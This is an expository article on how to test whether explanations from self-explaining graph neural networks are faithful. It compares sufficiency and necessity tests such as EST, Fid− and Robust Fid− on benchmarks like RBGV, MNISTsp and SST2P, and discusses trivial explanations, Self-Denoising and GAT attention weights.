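In the colour example, the green node scores well on both necessity and sufficiency. If a tester removes it, the classifier no longer receives a code and outputs a probability of 0.5, so the node looks necessary. Removing any code, however meaningless, has this effect, which is why Azzolin and colleagues consider necessity tests unsuitable for finding this problem. If the tester keeps only the green node, the graph has equal numbers of red and blue nodes (zero of each), so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays negative.

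Fid− would catch the violet node, because a graph containing only that node also has equal numbers of red and blue nodes and should be negative. Robust Fid−, which removes a random share of the edges outside the explanation, would catch neither node, because removing edges does not change the number of nodes of each colour.

The extension sufficiency test (EST) instead considers every graph that lies between the explanation and the full input:

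$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big).$$

Here $R$ is the explanation, $G$ is the input graph, $f$ is the network's output and $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. Lower scores are better. Suppose the explanation is the green node in a graph that also has five red and three blue nodes. One of the graphs between $R$ and $G$ contains only the green node and one blue node. Blue outnumbers red in this graph, so the prediction changes and EST rejects the explanation. Removing everything else at once would not produce this graph, and neither would removing only edges.

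EST uses the largest change instead of the average, so a removal that matters is not averaged out by many harmless ones. But trying every graph is usually impossible. With 80 red and blue nodes, there are about $10^{24}$ ways to choose which nodes to keep, before counting edges. Azzolin and colleagues instead draw 50 random graphs. Each draw keeps about half of the nodes outside the explanation, then about half of the remaining edges outside it.

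### A benchmark of explanations known to be unfaithful

Researchers had mostly checked faithfulness tests against planted answers or increasingly noisy explanations. Azzolin and colleagues instead checked them on versions of GSAT, SMGNN and DIR whose explanations they knew were unfaithful. These explanations consisted of irrelevant elements such as green and violet nodes, background pixels or punctuation.

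Besides RBGV and MUTAG, the benchmark includes MNISTsp and SST2P. MNISTsp consists of handwritten digits converted into graphs, where each node is a small patch of the image. SST2P consists of sentences classified by sentiment, each with one comma and one full stop as isolated nodes.

A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if any of the altered graphs changes the prediction or makes it highly uncertain. A necessity test such as Fid+ rejects it if the prediction stays the same. The table shows the range of rejection rates across the three networks. A higher rate is better because all the explanations are unfaithful. The swap test replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph that has the same label.

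| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | Swap test | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–11% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| MNISTsp | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 21–70% | 4–5% | 70–75% | 99% | 94–97% |
| SST2P | 8–51% | 9–44% | 4–14% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

The swap test has a weakness on RBGV because a replacement from a graph with the same label usually has the same majority colour. EST did best on RBGV and SST2P but still missed about half of the unfaithful explanations on RBGV.

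Random sampling can explain such misses. In the colour example, a positive graph might have three red and five blue nodes. If each of these nodes is kept with a probability of one half, a draw has a 36% chance of leaving at least as many red nodes as blue, which changes the ideal network's prediction. At least one of 50 draws will almost certainly do so. With 20 red and 60 blue nodes, the chance is only about 1 in 230,000 per draw. When Azzolin and colleagues increased the number of draws for GSAT on RBGV, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the other tests improved little or levelled off at around 17%. EST results are therefore comparable only if testers use the same number of draws.

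A test that rejected every explanation would also have a high rejection rate, so Azzolin and colleagues ran the tests on explanations that contained all the relevant information, such as every red node in a graph with a red majority. EST rejected 1–7% of these, but the swap test rejected 35–93%. Counterfactual fidelity, the measure proposed by Chen and colleagues, rejected 7–93%. The check covered only RBGV and MNISTsp.

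Explanations that look right can be unfaithful too. In a version of MNISTsp with two coloured patches that reveal the digit, the networks' explanations showed the digit and its immediate surroundings, as a person would expect. But the networks also relied on the colours. Swapping the patches' colours for those of another digit reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Robust Fid− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 16% of GSAT's, while EST rejected 51% and 54%.

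### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks with their usual objectives, choosing settings that encouraged small explanations. The table shows some results. Its last column describes examples from individual training runs, so other runs may have highlighted different nodes.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Robust Fid− | Typical explanation |
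|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 5.3% | digit and some background |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 95.5% | background |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | whole graph |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | 4.4% | emotional words |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | 14.4% | punctuation and common words |
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | 6.2% | one red or one blue node |
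| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | 36.8% | carbon and nitrogen atoms |

The two networks for MNISTsp show that a self-explaining design does not guarantee useful explanations. GSAT's scores had an AUC of 82.5% for finding the digit, while SMGNN's had 43.2%, which is worse than chance. SMGNN still classified most digits correctly, so it must have used information its explanations left out.

SMGNN's 99.5% rejection rate may be partly due to how the researchers converted its scores into subgraphs. In some graphs, no node reached the cutoff of 0.5, so for MNISTsp and MUTAG they rescaled each graph's scores to run from 0 to 1 before applying the cutoff. The highest-scoring node is then always part of the explanation, even if all the original scores were nearly equal. The rejection rate shows that the displayed subgraphs were insufficient, but not necessarily that SMGNN used them as a code.

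GSAT avoided rejection on SST2P only because nearly all its scores were close to 1, so the explanation contained the whole sentence. The only graph between that explanation and the input is the input itself, so EST cannot detect a change. More generally, EST does not detect redundancy, because adding irrelevant nodes to an explanation that passes never makes it fail.

EST can also reject faithful explanations, because its random draws often leave out-of-distribution graphs, such as impossible molecules on MUTAG. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve an unfaithful explanation than to reject a faithful one. But the risk makes GSAT's 64.5% on MUTAG hard to interpret, especially since they did not check how often EST rejects good explanations of molecules. Comparing the rate with that of random subgraphs of the same size would help.

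### When the smallest explanation says too little

A small explanation can be uninformative even if the classifier does not use a code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that the losses of GSAT and several similar networks are lowest exactly when the network returns trivial explanations, which are the smallest subgraphs that receive the same prediction as the full graph. The proof rules out codes by assuming that the classifier gives the true label for any graph. It also assumes perfect accuracy and an extractor that makes all-or-nothing selections.

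Suppose one network checks whether a graph has at least one edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. Both output "yes" for a triangle, and any single edge of the triangle is a trivial explanation for both outputs, so the explanation cannot show which rule the network follows. For a graph with three nodes and one edge, the first network still outputs "yes", but the second outputs "no" because one node is isolated. A user would expect the isolated node to be the explanation for the "no", but any of the three nodes on its own is an equally valid trivial explanation.

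Such an explanation can also get the worst possible score for faithfulness. If the rule is "has at least one edge", one edge of the triangle is sufficient but not necessary, so the harmonic mean of its sufficiency and necessity scores is zero. Only an explanation containing all three edges would have a necessity score above zero.

GSAT's explanations on RBGV were nearly trivial. In the run the researchers examined, it usually highlighted one red node for a negative label and one blue node for a positive one. A lone red node is enough for a negative label, but highlighting it does not show that the network compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. EST rejected 58.7% of the explanations in this run, Fid− rejected 0.9% and Robust Fid− rejected none.

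Trivial explanations are more useful when a label depends only on whether a motif is present. If graphs are positive exactly when they contain a certain ring, the smallest subgraph with the same label is the ring itself, and adding nodes or edges can't change the label. Azzolin and colleagues proved that trivial explanations of positive predictions in such tasks are also minimal sufficient explanations, which stay sufficient whatever else from the input is present and contain no smaller subgraph that does. Self-explaining networks are thus better suited to finding motifs than to explaining rules about counts or whole graphs.

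### Why one faithfulness score is not enough

Two tests of sufficiency can give the same explanation opposite scores. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some networks and graphs, changing which alterations a test allows can move its score from one end of the possible range to the other.

In the experiments, the choice of test also changed which of three networks scored highest. On an artificial motif dataset, a network called LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT scored 78 when the test allowed swapping the surroundings or removing edges. When it allowed only removing edges, LECI scored 82 and GSAT scored 84. These gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the rankings.

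Adding irrelevant edges to an explanation also leaves some necessity scores unchanged. If only one edge can affect a prediction, an explanation containing only that edge has the same Fid+ as one that also contains 99 others, because removing either explanation removes the edge that matters. Robust Fid+ is also the same for both, since it removes that edge with the same probability in each case.

Azzolin and colleagues suggest removing a fixed number of edges instead. They base the number on the average graph in the dataset, so it does not depend on the size of a particular explanation or graph. If an explanation has only one important edge, removing one edge at random will remove the important one half of the time when the explanation has two edges, but only a tenth of the time when it has ten. When GSAT's explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, their score fell from 54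 to 34, whereas Robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21.

Perfect faithfulness is not always a useful goal. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if changes outside it never affect the output and changes inside it always do. An injective network produces different outputs for different inputs, as GIN aims to do. For such a network, the only strictly faithful explanation of a molecule's label is the whole molecule. For a document in a citation graph, it is everything within k links of the document, where k is the number of layers in the network. These explanations are the same whatever the network has learned, so they can't show why a particular network produced its output, and a useful explanation has to ignore some small effects.

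Self-explaining networks can avoid this result if nothing outside the selected subgraph influences the classifier, but many designs let outside information reach it. GSAT gives irrelevant edges a score of about 0.7 instead of zero, and the readout may include nodes outside the explanation. Some classifiers also receive vectors that the extractor has mixed with information from elsewhere in the graph. Restricting the readout to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons. Forcing GSAT's scores to exactly 0 or 1 was less successful, reducing accuracy on the motif dataset from 92% to 53%.

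Even a classifier with no such leaks depends on which subgraph the extractor selects. A change elsewhere in the graph can therefore change the prediction by changing the selection. The colour code works this way, so blocking information from unselected nodes would not prevent it.

### Rerunning a network on its own explanation

Another way to check an explanation is to feed it back into the network and see whether the same edges are selected. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* that they often are not. The first mask changes the messages that nodes receive, which changes the nodes' vectors and therefore the scores of their edges. On BA-2Motifs, the scores of edges in the planted motif stayed fairly stable, while those of some irrelevant edges changed.

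Their method, Self-Denoising, lowers the scores of unstable edges. If an edge's score changes from $m^{(1)}$ to $m^{(2)}$, its new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\; (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4, while an edge that stays at 0.7 keeps its score and now ranks higher. Across four types of network and four datasets, this improved the AUC for finding the known answer in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4–6% to the computing time.

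However, a consistent explanation can still be a code. In the colour example, rerunning the network on the green node alone selects the green node again, and Self-Denoising would leave its score unchanged.

The penalty on large explanations can be too weak or too strong. Tai and colleagues note that a weak penalty can leave redundant edges in the explanation. The codes on RBGV and MNISTsp, however, appeared under strong pressure for small explanations. In Tai and colleagues' own experiments with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, a very strong penalty made even the scores of important edges unstable and reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 81%.

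### What follows for ordinary GAT weights

The theorems about codes and trivial explanations concern networks that select a subgraph and predict from it. An ordinary GAT does not do this, because it gives every neighbour a positive attention weight, so some of every message gets through, and it has no separate classifier that sees only the highlighted edges. Its training loss also does not penalise large explanations. Training therefore puts less pressure on a GAT to develop a code.

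Attention weights can still carry information of their own. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, demonstrated this with film reviews. Their model computed its attention weights from the whole review but could assign them only to the first five words and four extra tokens, A, B, C and D, which were the same in every review. A received 68.0% of the attention in positive training reviews and 0.1% in negative ones, where B, C and D together received 93.4%. The extra tokens were unrelated to the reviews' content, but the distribution of attention among them revealed the label.

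The same could happen in a graph attention layer. Suppose a node has two neighbours that always send the values 1 and −1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 0.8, and swapping them gives −0.8. Since the messages are fixed, the difference in output must come from whatever determines the weights, such as the features of the receiving node. In later layers, that node's vector also contains information from other parts of the graph. A plot that draws edges with higher weights as thicker lines would then highlight a neighbour whose message is the same in every graph.

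GATv2 can reverse the weights in this way. The original GAT's static attention prevents this reversal within one head, but LeakyReLU can still flatten weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.61 and 0.39. The output then falls from 0.8 to about 0.22, a difference a later layer could use. These examples show only that attention weights can act as a code. Bai and colleagues studied text models with severe limits on where they could attend, and their results do not show how often ordinary GATs use attention weights this way.

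Redundancy is a more immediate concern. Tai and colleagues compared four networks, including one they call GAT, which differs from the original GAT because it applies its attention scores as a mask on a GIN. It was trained only to classify, with no penalty on the size of its explanations. On Mutagenicity, it had the best Fid− of the four, 0.37%, compared with 1.11% for GSAT. But its explanations were larger, with a size score of 89% compared with GSAT's 44%, and it was the least accurate at finding the known answer. Its Fid− may be low simply because the mask kept most of the molecule.

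A tester can apply EST to an ordinary GAT by choosing a set of high-weight edges as the explanation. If the explanation fails, either something outside those edges can change the prediction, or the network gave an unreliable output on a graph unlike those it was trained on. If it passes, the edges appear sufficient on the graphs tested. Neither result shows that a larger attention weight means a larger influence on the prediction.
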